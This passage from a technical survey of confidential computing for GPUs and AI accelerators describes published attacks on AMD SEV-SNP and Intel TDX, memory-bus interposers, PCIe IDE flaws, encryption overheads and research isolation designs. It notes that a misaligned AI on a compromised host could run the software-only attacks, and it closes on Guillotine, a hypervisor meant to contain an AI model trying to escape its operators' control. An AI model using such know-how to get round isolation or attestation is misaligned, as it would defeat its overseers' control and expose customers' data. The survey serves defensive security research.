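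Gu and colleagues reach the same conclusion and treat the confidential VM as a critical part of the GPU's trusted base. The attacker would not need a flaw in the GPU.

NVIDIA requires AMD processors to support SEV, the older technology, and recommends SEV-SNP to protect the integrity of memory. Schlüter and Shinde (2026) note in *Staleus* that SEV without SNP does not guarantee this integrity and that experts widely consider it insecure by design.

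Under SEV-SNP, a security processor on AMD's chip manages the confidential VMs. It fills in the reverse map table, which records each memory page's owner and access permissions. It also signs the attestation reports. TDX instead relies on trusted Intel firmware that runs on the CPU's main cores and controls each confidential VM's page tables.

### Attacks that need only software

These attacks matter most when the attacker is malware or a misaligned AI, which could carry them out remotely after taking over the host. Most of the recent attacks target AMD.

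*RMPocalypse* (2025) broke SEV-SNP with one write to the reverse map table and reported that every AMD generation that supports SEV-SNP (Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5) was vulnerable. In *Heracles*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025) exploited the hypervisor's ability to move a VM's encrypted pages in memory, which can leak their contents. AMD released mitigations for Heracles that autumn (The Hacker News, 2025).

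Several attacks from 2026 exploit the connections inside the chip. AMD's processors consist of several pieces of silicon that exchange data over an internal network, the Infinity Fabric. The *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* explains the underlying problem. SEV-SNP is supposed to work even if the hypervisor and the BIOS are hostile, yet both can still change how this network routes traffic. The security processor assumes that its reads and writes reach the right place, and the attacks make that assumption false:

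- In *Fabricked* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026), the attacker misroutes the security processor's writes so that they never arrive, which leaves the reverse map table badly set up. The attacker can then read and change a confidential VM's memory and forge attestation reports.
- BreakFAST redirects the security processor's own accesses to the chip's configuration registers. The attacker can use this to switch off the IOMMU's protection of a confidential VM, after which any device can reach its memory by DMA.
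- Staleus makes the security processor bypass the CPU's caches, so that it works with out-of-date data. The attacker uses the mismatch to turn on debugging for a VM that forbids it, then reads and writes its memory.
- Mior sends the security processor's writes to a graphics card that the attacker controls. The card probably returns the expected values when the processor checks its work, so start-up finishes without an error while part of the real table stays empty.

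An attacker needs only control of the hypervisor to use Staleus. Schlüter and Shinde tested it on a Zen 4 and a Zen 5 processor and report that it always succeeds. To use Mior, the attacker must also control the BIOS and have a suitable PCIe device, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The ETH Zurich team ran Mior on one Zen 5 processor, an EPYC 9135, and gained access to a confidential VM's memory in all 1,000 attempts.

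The Mior team also copied the measurement of a harmless VM into a malicious one, so the malicious VM's attestation reports described the harmless software. If that VM had a genuine H100 attached, a customer who checked both the VM's and the GPU's reports might hand over model weights to a machine under the attacker's control.

Other software attacks give the attacker less. In *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues), the attacker alters the stack pointer, which a program uses to find its return addresses and local data. *SKYFALL* describes a leak of data that the CPU leaves in its cache. The researchers recovered a disk encryption key from a test VM that they had modified to pause while the key was in the CPU's registers. A real attacker could reach the same moment with a known method of stepping through the VM. A GPU session key might be stolen the same way.

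Intel's TDX has had software flaws too. Gu and colleagues cite TDXploit (2025), which steps through a confidential VM and monitors the cache, and TELESCOPE (2026), which leaks data through performance counters on a neighbouring core. The attacks on AMD's security processor don't apply to TDX, because it does not use such a processor as its root of trust.

AMD treats attacks by a hostile hypervisor as its responsibility. It accepted Staleus as a flaw within the scope of SEV-SNP, assigned it CVE-2025-54509 and issued an advisory. AMD lists security processor firmware for Mior and a CPU microcode update for Skyfall, both dated 12 August 2026. The Hacker News reported in November that AMD planned to send server makers the broader platform firmware for Skyfall that month and for Mior in December. Customers then have to get a BIOS update from their server's manufacturer, so some machines will stay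 exposed for longer.

A customer who rents a server has to rely on its attestation report to know whether the operator installed these updates. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root seed behind the attestation keys of EPYC Milan, AMD's older Zen 3 server processor. Anyone with that seed could probably sign a report that made an outdated machine look up to date.

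### Attacks that need access to the machine

A server's main memory is encrypted less strongly than its GPU traffic. AES-GCM, which protects the GPU traffic, gives every message a new nonce and an authentication tag. Intel and AMD leave out the nonce to keep overhead reasonable when protecting very large memories, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The CPU also can't detect whether encrypted data is current or an old copy.

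Someone with physical access can exploit this with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the rest of the machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built one for DDR5 memory from second-hand parts for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

Their interposer only read the encrypted traffic on the memory bus. While an Intel server signed an attestation report, the team matched repeated patterns in that traffic to parts of the secret key. This gave them Intel's certification key from a machine that passed Intel's checks as fully up to date, and with it they could sign a false TDX report for any computer. They also extracted signing keys from a confidential VM on a Zen 5 processor with ciphertext hiding, an AMD feature that stops the hypervisor, but not a device on the memory bus, from reading encrypted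 memory.

The attack on NVIDIA's confidential computing then needed no flaw in the GPU. The team combined a false TDX report with a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer, which worked because nothing tied the GPU in the report to the machine doing the work. Two applications, one for hosting programming notebooks and one for serving a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running unprotected.

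In DDRop, a 2026 attack, the interposer also interferes with memory by making the memory module discard selected writes without the CPU detecting it, so old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) puts its cost at under $200. On a TDX system, the researchers discarded the writes that should have cleared a new page table. The table kept contents they had planted, which gave their VM access to a victim's memory. They also overwrote a VM's launch measurement, so a VM they controlled could pass as a trusted one. The attacker needs control of the server's software and a short time alone with the machine.

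Malware or a misaligned AI would need a person's help to install an interposer, but a dishonest data-centre operator could install one directly. Protection against such operators is one of the main reasons customers pay for confidential computing.

The manufacturers have mostly declined to fix this. In its response to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no mitigations because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel also considers physical attacks out of scope, and that Intel told them a microcode update could not change the memory encryption of existing CPUs.

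NVIDIA aims to prevent interposers on PCIe and DDR memory from leaking data or code, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper, which was updated two months before TEE.fail became public. NVIDIA can encrypt what crosses PCIe, but the DDR memory belongs to the CPU, so NVIDIA depends on CPU makers to protect it, and they exclude such attacks from their guarantees.

For current hardware, Chuang and colleagues recommend checking where a server is, or accepting only particular CPUs known to be in secure buildings. Several blockchain projects that relied on confidential VMs have begun to do so.

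## Encrypted PCIe and NVLink links, and what encryption costs

Staging buffers protect data crossing the bus, but the CPU has to encrypt and copy every transfer in software. Gu and colleagues also see a security drawback, because developers have to work out which data needs protecting on each path and may miss some.

Trusted I/O is the planned replacement for staging buffers. It moves the encryption into hardware at each end of the PCIe link and lets an approved GPU read and write a confidential VM's private memory directly. Blackwell GPUs have the hardware for it, but benchmarks from mid-2026 still used staging buffers.

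### How trusted I/O works

Trusted I/O combines three standard protocols. SPDM, which NVIDIA's driver already uses to agree on session keys, identifies the device. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) protects the packets on the link. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) keeps the host from changing the device's configuration after the confidential VM has approved it.

The TEE security manager, a trusted component on the CPU's side, first uses SPDM to check the GPU's certificates and signed measurements and to agree on session keys. The host can block this exchange, but it can't pass off an emulated GPU, or one with altered firmware, as genuine.

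The security manager then uses the SPDM session to give the GPU its IDE keys, and loads the same keys into the CPU's PCIe port. From then on, the hardware encrypts the contents of each packet with AES-GCM and computes a tag that also covers the header. The header normally stays readable, because switches need the address to route the packet. Someone tapping the link can therefore see where data goes and how much is sent, but can't alter a program or its destination without the tag check failing. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that any switch between the CPU and GPU must be able to pass IDE packets through.

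IDE alone would not stop a compromised host, because the CPU port would encrypt the hypervisor's writes too. IDE packets therefore include a T bit, which the CPU sets only for accesses that belong to a confidential VM. The GPU blocks access to its protected registers and memory unless the bit is set. The tag covers this bit, so nobody on the link can change it.

TDISP closes a different gap. The host normally configures PCIe devices, including the addresses of their BAR windows. Without a lock, it could wait until the VM had checked the GPU and then change the settings. TDISP defines four states:

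| State | What the GPU does | What the host can do |
|---|---|---|
| CONFIG_UNLOCKED | Accepts configuration, but no trusted traffic | Change the settings freely |
| CONFIG_LOCKED | Holds its settings fixed while the VM reviews them | Force an error by changing a locked setting |
| RUN | Accepts trusted traffic and can access the VM's private memory | Force an error, or stop the GPU |
| ERROR | Refuses trusted traffic and keeps the VM's data closed | Have the GPU reset to the unlocked state |

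When the GPU locks, it issues a random number, and it enters the RUN state only if the start request contains that number. If the host has the GPU unlocked after the VM approves it, changes a setting and has it locked again, the GPU issues a new number, so a start request with the old one fails.

These protocols would keep a compromised host from sending its own commands or programs to a GPU in the RUN state, but they don't examine programs that come from the confidential VM.

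### How the CPU controls access to private memory

Intel's version of trusted I/O is TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO. Both use the IOMMU to restrict which devices can access a confidential VM's memory, but the hypervisor no longer controls those restrictions.

With TDX Connect, Intel's trusted TDX firmware manages the address translations for the GPU's requests to private memory. The IOMMU enforces those translations and admits only devices assigned to the VM. AMD's IOMMU uses a Secure Device Table, which records each device's security attributes, and SEV-TIO permits DMA to private memory only after the VM has accepted the device.

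When an approved GPU requests a page of model weights from a VM's private memory, the CPU's port checks the packet's tag, and the IOMMU confirms that the GPU belongs to that VM and may access the page. If a hostile network card requests the same address, the IOMMU blocks the request, even if the hypervisor would allow it.

Direct access weakens the VM's protection against a compromised GPU. With staging buffers, such a GPU can reach only shared memory and the data that the VM sends it. Trusted I/O adds the GPU to the VM's trusted base, as Gu and colleagues point out for TDX Connect, so an attacker who exploited a bug in the GPU's firmware could read or change any private memory that the IOMMU opened to the GPU.

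Trusted I/O also doesn't fix security flaws in the CPU. BreakFAST, one of the 2026 attacks on AMD processors, disables the IOMMU's protection of a confidential VM, and trusted I/O depends on that protection even more than staging buffers do.

### What is available at the end of 2026

Trusted I/O requires support from the GPU, CPU, firmware, operating system and driver. Linux gained its first support for device authentication and PCIe link encryption in version 6.19, released in February 2026. According to Gu and colleagues, the kernel's developers planned to add the rest in later versions.

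On the CPU side, Intel (2025) said in a December advisory that it expected the first production release of TDX Connect to come with version 2.1 of the TDX module. The server in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, published in June 2026, ran version 2.0.14.

NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs use staging buffers, and according to the company's white paper, only Blackwell offers trusted I/O. Blackwell's software has lagged behind its hardware. Release notes from NVIDIA (2025) for driver 580 list only staging buffers for both generations, and Gu and colleagues found the same in the notes for driver 590. The June 2026 benchmark used driver 595.71.05, dated 28 April in NVIDIA's *Version 595.71.05(Linux)/596.36(Windows)* (2026), and reported that the hardware and driver support that TDISP needs was not yet shipping for its set-up.

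NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* presents Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, as the third generation of the company's confidential computing, but that doesn't establish which PCIe method Rubin's software uses. AMD recommends pairing the MI350P with EPYC 9005 processors, which doesn't establish the method either, because the two could work together through either staging buffers or trusted I/O.

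### The IDE flaws of December 2025

CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) describes three flaws that Intel employees found in the IDE standard. None of them breaks the encryption. They concern genuine packets that a receiver accepts at the wrong time or on behalf of the wrong VM. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) gives the clearest account of the causes:

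| Flaw | What goes wrong | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-9612 | The receiver may not notice that someone has reordered or repeated packets | It uses out-of-date data |
| CVE-2025-9613 | After a request times out, a new request can reuse its tag, the number that matches replies to requests | A late reply goes to the wrong recipient |
| CVE-2025-9614 | Old writes can remain in transit when a device gets a new owner | The previous owner's writes take effect in the new owner's session |

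The third comes closest to code injection. In principle, an attacker could rent a GPU, leave writes in transit and have the hypervisor assign the GPU to another customer. The notices from CERT, Intel and AMD don't report a working attack of this kind.

Intel and AMD rate all three flaws at 1.8 out of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9614* (2025) lists the third at 6.5 on an older version of the scale, where Intel gives it 3.0. The low scores partly reflect Intel's assumption that the attacker already has privileged access to the host. That assumption is reasonable for most flaws, but trusted I/O is designed to resist an attacker with that access. A better reason not to worry is that the staging buffers on today's NVIDIA GPUs don't rely on IDE.

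Intel lists its Xeon 6 processors with P-cores as affected, AMD believes its EPYC 9005 series may be, and NVIDIA told CERT that its products are not. PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains the PCIe standard, has issued a correction and drafted a change for versions 6.5 and 7.1 that addresses reordering. Hardware makers have to deliver the fixes in firmware. Intel also recommends the first production release of TDX Connect as an extra defence against the third flaw.

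### Links between GPUs

Large models are often split across several GPUs, which exchange partial results over NVLink many times for each word the model produces. Hopper's first confidential computing software allowed only one GPU per confidential VM, so there was no NVLink traffic to protect.

Gu and colleagues explain how GPUs could exchange data without trusting NVLink. The sending GPU encrypts the data and puts it in the small unprotected part of its memory. The receiving GPU copies it from there and decrypts it into its own protected region. Each pair of GPUs needs its own keys, so a server with eight GPUs would need keys for 28 pairs.

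In Hopper's Protected PCIe mode, NVIDIA left NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed. One confidential VM receives all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. Traffic to and from the CPU still goes through encrypted staging buffers. NVIDIA extended attestation to measure the switches as well as the GPUs.

Because no other customer has a GPU on that NVLink network, the main risk is someone tapping the wires. A reply in the forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that physical attackers could read the traffic. They would need an analyser for a proprietary link and would probably have to modify the circuit board, which might disturb the signal enough for the customer to notice. According to the reply, the mode explicitly trades security for performance.

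Protected PCIe mode also can't replace its encryption keys while running, according to the driver 580 release notes. If a copy engine runs out of message numbers, transfers fail and the customer has to restart the confidential VM.

Blackwell encrypts NVLink in hardware, at close to full speed according to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. Driver 580 still limited each confidential VM to one Blackwell GPU, but a user in the same thread later reported eight B200s working with encrypted NVLink on driver 590.

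How much a compromised neighbouring GPU could reach depends on the mode:

- In Hopper's single-GPU mode, neighbours can reach only the unprotected memory, where the sensitive data is encrypted.
- In Protected PCIe mode, all eight GPUs are inside the same barrier. A compromised one could read whatever the others send it, and probably any of their memory that the VM has opened to it.
- Blackwell's encryption should stop a GPU outside the VM's group, which lacks the keys. A compromised GPU inside the group has the keys it needs for its normal work, so it could do about as much damage as on Hopper.

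A customer has to check the attestation report of every GPU in the group, because one with hostile firmware could expose the others' work.

### Why the slowdown varies so much

Data in GPU memory is not encrypted, so almost all of the slowdown comes from traffic with the CPU and other GPUs. A job that computes for a long time between transfers loses little speed, but one that stops often to communicate can lose a third or more.

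The table shows how much throughput fell with confidential computing on. The B200 results are from the June 2026 benchmark, and the fine-tuning results are from *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026). The B300 serving result is from NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, and the H100 result is from *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025).

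| Hardware | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 B200 | Serving Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% |
| 1 B200 | Serving Qwen2.5-72B, adapted software | About 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| 8 B200s | Serving MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% |
| 8 B200s | Serving MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 256 tokens | 14% |
| B300 server | Serving Qwen3.5-397B, adapted software | 1.0–7.5% |
| 1 H100 | Swapping three small models in and out of GPU memory | 31–41% |
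| 8 B200s | Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 12% |
| 8 B200s | Training the same model, 8-bit numbers | 19% |
| 8 H200s | Fine-tuning all of Gemma 4 31B | 18% |
| 8 H200s | Fine-tuning Gemma 4 31B with small adapters | 32% |
| 8 B300s | Fine-tuning all of Llama 3.3 70B | 21% |
| 8 B300s | Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B with small adapters | 30% |

Small differences in the table don't mean much, because many of the results come from a single run. The reported noise in the B200 benchmark's single serving runs is about two percentage points. NVIDIA's 14 tests showed an average loss of about 4%, and only two reached its headline figure of 98% of normal performance.

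**Launching GPU programs** is a large part of the cost of serving a language model. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can take hundreds of launches. On a B200, one launch took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 with confidential computing on, so a rough estimate is:

extra time per step ≈ number of launches × 12 microseconds

In the benchmark's test with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, each step took 4.51 milliseconds normally and 6.79 in confidential mode. The difference of 2.28 milliseconds fits the formula, given roughly 185 launches per step. But the formula underestimates the difference in a synthetic test with 181 launches, predicting 2.2 milliseconds when the measured figure was 3.7. With eight GPUs in the VM, a launch took about 31 microseconds, so 12 microseconds is better treated as a minimum.

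CUDA graphs, the prepared sequences mentioned in the first section, let the CPU start many GPU programs with one command. When the synthetic test used a graph for the whole step, the slowdown fell from 141% to 4%.

The other large slowdown comes from sending each new token back to the CPU. Normally this copy runs in the background while the serving software prepares the next step. In confidential mode the software has to wait for the copy, so the GPU sits idle. This idle time accounts for most of the 34–39% loss for Qwen3-8B. Moving the copy to a separate thread lets the main software keep working, which is one reason adapted software loses much less.

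Verma and Drean found a similar range. The delay between tokens grew by as little as 1% with adapted software. With standard vLLM, it grew by about 30% on a busy server and more than doubled when there were few requests. Their company, Tinfoil, serves models this way, so it has a practical interest in finding the causes.

**Bulk transfers** slow down more than either. The B200 benchmark measured about 10 GB/s in one test and 3.5 GB/s in another, against 51.6 GB/s without confidential computing. An early figure of about 4 GB/s for encrypted transfers is out of date as a general limit, though some transfers are still that slow. NVIDIA's software uses only one CPU core at a time to encrypt data for each GPU, and one core can encrypt at most about 13.9 GB/s.

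The slowdown also depends on the type of memory. Programmers usually speed up transfers by using pinned memory, which the operating system keeps in one place so that the GPU can fetch it directly. On a B300, Verma and Drean measured 55.7 GB/s from pinned memory normally and 4–11 GB/s in confidential mode. Ordinary memory slowed only from 19.2 to 15.0 GB/s, which made it faster than pinned memory in confidential mode.

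A drop from 51.6 to 3.5 GB/s increases the time to load 150 GB of weights from three seconds to about 43. The delay hardly matters for a server that loads a model once and runs it for a week, but it is a serious problem for one that often switches models. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues tested an H100 server that kept replacing one model with another. With a 40-second deadline, it finished about half of its requests on time in confidential mode and 70% with that mode off.

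**Traffic between GPUs** accounts for much of the cost of training, and of serving models too large for one GPU. On B200s, encrypting NVLink reduced its bandwidth by about 11% when copy engines moved the data and 18% when compute cores did. Encryption also increased the time for a small write from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. When results from all the GPUs were added up, a common operation, bandwidth fell from 185 to 156 GB/s, or 16%, although the benchmark's text gives about 10%.

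Encryption may not be the main cause of the delay, however. Verma and Drean measured an extra 10–15 microseconds for each small exchange on Blackwell and 9–13 on Hopper, where NVLink is unencrypted. They attribute the delay to work the GPU's firmware does before each exchange in confidential mode, but they couldn't inspect the firmware to check.

Operators can reduce this slowdown by splitting a model so that its GPUs communicate less. MiniMax-M2.7 lost about 3% of its throughput on eight B200s but only 1.5% on four, and the four GPUs still delivered 94% of the eight-GPU speed. The slowdown is also smaller for longer answers, because the GPUs exchange the most data while the model processes the prompt, and that delay is spread over more tokens.

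Developers can fine-tune a model by training adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and leaving the original weights unchanged. Each step takes less arithmetic than in full fine-tuning but almost as many launches and exchanges, so confidential computing takes up a larger share of the time.

Trusted I/O should speed up bulk transfers by removing the staging buffers. If both devices supported TDISP, it could also restore direct transfers between GPUs and network cards, which confidential mode currently blocks. Its effect on launch delay is less clear. Verma and Drean found that most of the launch delay on Blackwell came from setting up the encryption rather than from the encryption itself, and much of that set-up might remain even with faster link hardware.

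## Guards built into the accelerator or placed on the bus

The protections in the last two sections give one confidential VM control of a GPU, so they fail if an attacker takes over that VM or breaks the CPU features behind it. Researchers have designed other guards that sit inside the accelerator or on the path to it, and a few of them need no trusted software on the host's CPU. (An accelerator is a chip that speeds up one kind of computing, such as a GPU or a dedicated AI chip.)

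Wang and colleagues sort the 51 designs in their survey by where the controlling components are. The 16 host-type designs put them on the CPU's side, and the 31 accelerator-type designs put them in the accelerator or in extra hardware attached to it. The four mixed designs, including Intel's and AMD's trusted I/O, split control between the two sides.

These groups only roughly match the position of the guard. The accelerator group includes both modified chips and separate boxes on the bus, although a box on the bus has far less information about what the chip is doing. Across all three groups, 42 of the 51 designs rely on a CPU's enclaves or confidential VMs.

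### Guards inside the accelerator

Graviton, the 2018 design by Volos and colleagues, stops a hostile driver from attaching a victim's memory to its own command queue. The driver still chooses which pages of GPU memory a program gets, but it has to ask the GPU's command processor to change the page tables. (The command processor fetches entries from the command queues and passes them to the right engine.)

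Graviton divides GPU memory into three regions. The host can read and write the first, which is for items such as completion signals. The second holds programs, data and page tables, and the host can't reach it through the BAR windows. Only the command processor can access the third, where it keeps encryption keys and a record of who owns each page in the second region. The record needs 8 bytes for every 4 KB page, or about 12 MB on a card with 6 GB of memory.

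Suppose an application runs in a CPU enclave, together with its GPU libraries, and wants to start one program on a Graviton GPU:

1. The application creates a pair of keys. The driver asks the command processor for a new queue and passes on the public key.
2. The command processor checks that the pages for the queue's description and page directory are free and closed to the host. It locks them to the new owner, clears the page directory and creates a secret queue key.
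3. The GPU encrypts the queue key with the application's public key and returns it in a signed statement, which also gives the firmware version and shows whether debugging is on. The application checks the signature and decrypts the key. The host carries these messages but can't read the key.
4. The application requests memory. The driver picks the pages, and the command processor confirms that nobody else owns them before adding them to the page tables. It also returns a tagged summary, which the application uses to check that the driver picked closed pages.
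5. The application's libraries copy a small decryption program to the GPU, unencrypted. The command processor computes a fingerprint of the copy in GPU memory, and the application compares it with its own.
6. The application encrypts the program it wants to run, and a copy engine moves it into GPU memory. The decryption program checks its tag and decrypts it in place.
7. The application encrypts the launch command with the queue key and a counter. The command processor checks and decrypts the command, then starts the program.

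As on the H100, the tag and the counter expose an altered or repeated launch command. If the driver tries to map one of the program's pages into another application's queue, the command processor detects that the page has a different owner and blocks the mapping.

Wang and colleagues object that protecting each command separately doesn't show that a whole AI job ran in the right order, so a hostile host could insert or rearrange tasks. Graviton's counter seems to prevent this within a single queue. The objection is stronger when several parties who distrust each other contribute to one job, because anyone with the queue key can issue valid commands in any order.

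The host can still delete a protected queue on a Graviton GPU at any time, which stops the job, though the command processor erases the job's memory first. The host can also open its own queues, so Graviton keeps an attacker's program out of the victim's memory but not off the GPU. The design also depends on the CPU enclave, since an attacker who stole the queue key from it could launch any program in the victim's name.

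ITX (IPU Trusted Extensions) doesn't need an enclave. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes how Microsoft and Graphcore built it into Graphcore's GC200 AI chip. The chip's 1,472 cores each have their own memory, about 900 MB in total.

The GC200's programming model makes it easier to exclude the host. Graphcore's compiler assigns work to each core and schedules data movement in advance, whereas on a GPU the host's libraries and driver do much of this while the job runs. A developer can therefore compile and encrypt a complete GC200 job on a trusted computer, then send it through an untrusted host.

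An earlier paper, *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022), explains how a job starts. A separate security chip on the board waits until traffic with the host has stopped, switches the accelerator into trusted mode and erases the cores' memory. In this mode, the host can't access that memory or the configuration registers. Only a reset can end trusted mode, and it erases both the memory and the registers.

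The security chip then signs a report on the accelerator's settings and the job. After checking the report, the people who supplied the program and data send the chip their decryption keys. The cores fetch the program from main memory in 1 KB blocks, and circuits near the PCIe connection decrypt and check each block as it arrives. Each block carries a number assigned by the compiler, so a core can reject a genuine block that the host delivered in the wrong place.

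Unlike the H100's attestation report, which leaves out the program, ITX's report identifies the job, so a data owner can withhold the keys from a program nobody has reviewed. The host can still end a protected job or use the accelerator in its normal mode, which has none of these protections. ITX therefore protects other people's work from a compromised host, but it doesn't stop the host from running its own program on its own data, since that requires no one else's keys.

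### Guards between the host and the accelerator

*Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) describes HIX, which puts the guard at the CPU's end of the bus. HIX leaves the GPU unchanged and moves its driver into an enclave. The CPU blocks any other software's writes to the GPU's BAR windows before they become packets. The root complex, which connects the CPU to the PCIe bus, also blocks changes to the addresses that route packets to the GPU.

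A guard in this position can identify which software is making a request. That information is usually lost once a write reaches the bus, because ordinary packets from the CPU carry the same sender identifier whether they come from a protected program or a compromised kernel. But HIX requires a modified CPU and trusts whatever the driver's enclave sends. Wang and colleagues also list HIX among the designs that leave PCIe traffic exposed to someone tapping the link.

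HETEE (Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment) works with unmodified chips. Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2019), a different team from the one behind the 2017 GPU attacks, describe it in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment*. A PCIe switch connects the host, the accelerators and a security controller, which is a separate computer with its own processor, memory and operating system. The controller configures the switch so that protected GPUs don't appear in the host's address space.

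The host can send the controller only requests for accelerators, encrypted and signed code, and encrypted data. The controller checks and decrypts the code, then runs it with its own copy of the GPU driver. The host never operates a protected GPU, although it can delay messages and measure how long a job takes.

The switch can also lend GPUs to the host when no protected job needs them, so the controller has to clean each GPU before taking it back. On an NVIDIA TITAN X, the team's cleaning programs overwrote the main memories and caches in about 100 milliseconds. NVIDIA's reset tool took 975 milliseconds, and the team couldn't determine everything the tool had cleared. Turning off the power cleared everything, but it took minutes.

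HETEE's design assumes that malicious code on a GPU can't prevent a reset. This assumption depends on signed firmware, because altered firmware might report a reset without performing one. The 2017 attack on a Tesla C2075 showed that a GPU's firmware can be replaced.

The first version of HETEE put the whole GPU software stack on the controller. *Enabling Rack-scale Confidential Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that moves most of the stack to small servers that run the protected jobs, so a flaw in the GPU driver is less likely to endanger the controller. The controller checks each server before a job, and the system restores the server and its accelerators to a secure state afterwards.

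HETEE checks where a program came from and whether it arrived intact. To keep a compromised host from running its own code, an operator would also have to limit who can submit signed code and ban lending GPUs back to the host.

A controller for a whole data centre could easily become a bottleneck. *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing* (Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues, 2022) describes a design that reduces the controller's load by letting accelerators with their own protection communicate directly over encrypted connections. Only unprotected accelerators need the controller, and each serves one customer at a time. The design trusts all the code that customers run on the accelerators they rent.

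Wang and colleagues also include a 2025 controller that encrypts and filters PCIe packets for unmodified accelerators. Its developers used it with NVIDIA's T4 and A100 and with chips from Enflame and Tenstorrent. The normal driver runs in a confidential VM, alongside a small program that encrypts traffic between the VM and the controller. Existing software keeps working, but the accelerator is again only as safe as the confidential VM.

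### What a filter can tell from a packet

A PCIe packet's header usually gives the type of request, the sender's identifier, an address and a length. A filter can enforce useful rules with these fields alone:

| Packet | Rule the filter can enforce | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| Write to a GPU register | Allow only the doorbell | A doorbell write that starts a hostile program |
| Write to GPU memory | Allow only certain addresses | Code sent to an address meant for data |
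| GPU's read from main memory | Allow only certain buffers | A hostile program that the host put in one of them |
| Change to the GPU's bus settings | Block it during a job | Settings changed by ordinary commands |
| Request from a network card | Block it by its sender identifier | An attack through a card that the operator allows |

Suppose a filter lets the host write model weights to one range of GPU memory and checks only packet headers. It would also let an attacker write a hostile program there, because a 4 KB program and a 4 KB block of weights can arrive in packets with identical headers. The attacker then sends a command to launch the program, which the filter allows because the command arrives in the usual buffer.

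To stop this, the filter would have to trace every launch back to the packets that delivered its program, the much larger task described in the first section. Encryption makes this harder. If the GPU decrypts the traffic, the filter can't read the commands. If the filter decrypts it, the traffic is unprotected between the filter and an ordinary GPU, so HETEE needs a tamper-resistant box around the controller, switch and accelerators.

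Even a filter with a complete copy of the program couldn't reliably judge whether it was harmful, because no general method can predict everything an arbitrary program will do. A filter could more realistically check whether the program is on a list of approved programs.

### What the teams built and what it cost

Only some of these designs exist as hardware, and the teams tested them on different workloads, so the costs are not directly comparable.

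| Design | What the team built | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Graviton | Emulation with unmodified GPUs | 17–33% |
| ITX | Circuits in a real chip, tested on a development board | Under 5% when training |
| HIX | Emulated CPU changes with a real GPU | 26% on average |
| HETEE, 2019 | Partial prototype with four Tesla M40s | 12.34% of throughput when running models, 9.87% when training |
| HETEE, 2020 | Complete hardware system | At most 2.17% when running ResNet152, 0.95% when training it |
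| Dhar and colleagues, 2024 | Synthesised hardware design | 1.5–5% |

Graviton's lower figure assumes a hardware encryption engine that the team didn't have. Their software took 3 microseconds to decrypt each launch command, and they estimated that a hardware engine would take about 30 nanoseconds. Without that assumption, training an image classifier slowed by 53% and testing it by 57%. The emulation also made some steps slower than they would be on a real Graviton GPU, so neither figure is a good forecast of the slowdown on real hardware. NVIDIA's H100, which uses several similar ideas, is better evidence that this kind of protection can work in a product.

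HETEE's 2019 prototype tested speed but left much of the security design untested. The processor on its controller board couldn't run NVIDIA's driver, so the controller decrypted each task and sent it back to the untrusted host, which operated the GPUs. This detour took up 14.6% of the total time on average. The delay for a single inference task rose by 121.4%, much more than one would expect from the loss of throughput.

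The 2020 results are more convincing because they come from a complete system. But ResNet152 is a favourable test because it is a large network that keeps a GPU busy for a long time between transfers.

ITX has the strongest hardware evidence of the research designs. Its encryption circuits handle 32 GB/s in total across both directions, the full speed of the chip's PCIe connection, and the additions take up less than 1% of the chip. Vaswani and colleagues still call the support experimental and expect it to need significant work before production. The security chip sits outside the accelerator, so someone with physical access could attack the wires between the two chips.

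*Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale* (Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) estimates that its controller could support up to 2,236 AI accelerators, but nobody has run a data centre of that size behind the controller.

### Designs for a misaligned AI

Most of these guards protect a cloud customer from the cloud's operator. Two proposals from 2025 start from the risks of AI itself.

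*Guillotine*, by Mickens, Radway and Netravali, addresses an AI model that tries to escape its operators' control. The hypervisor would run on separate processor cores from the model and use memory that the model's cores have no connection to. To use a GPU, network card or disk, the model would have to send a request to the hypervisor cores, which could record, check or refuse it. The hypervisor could also forbid new executable pages, so the model couldn't write new machine code into memory and run it on the CPU.

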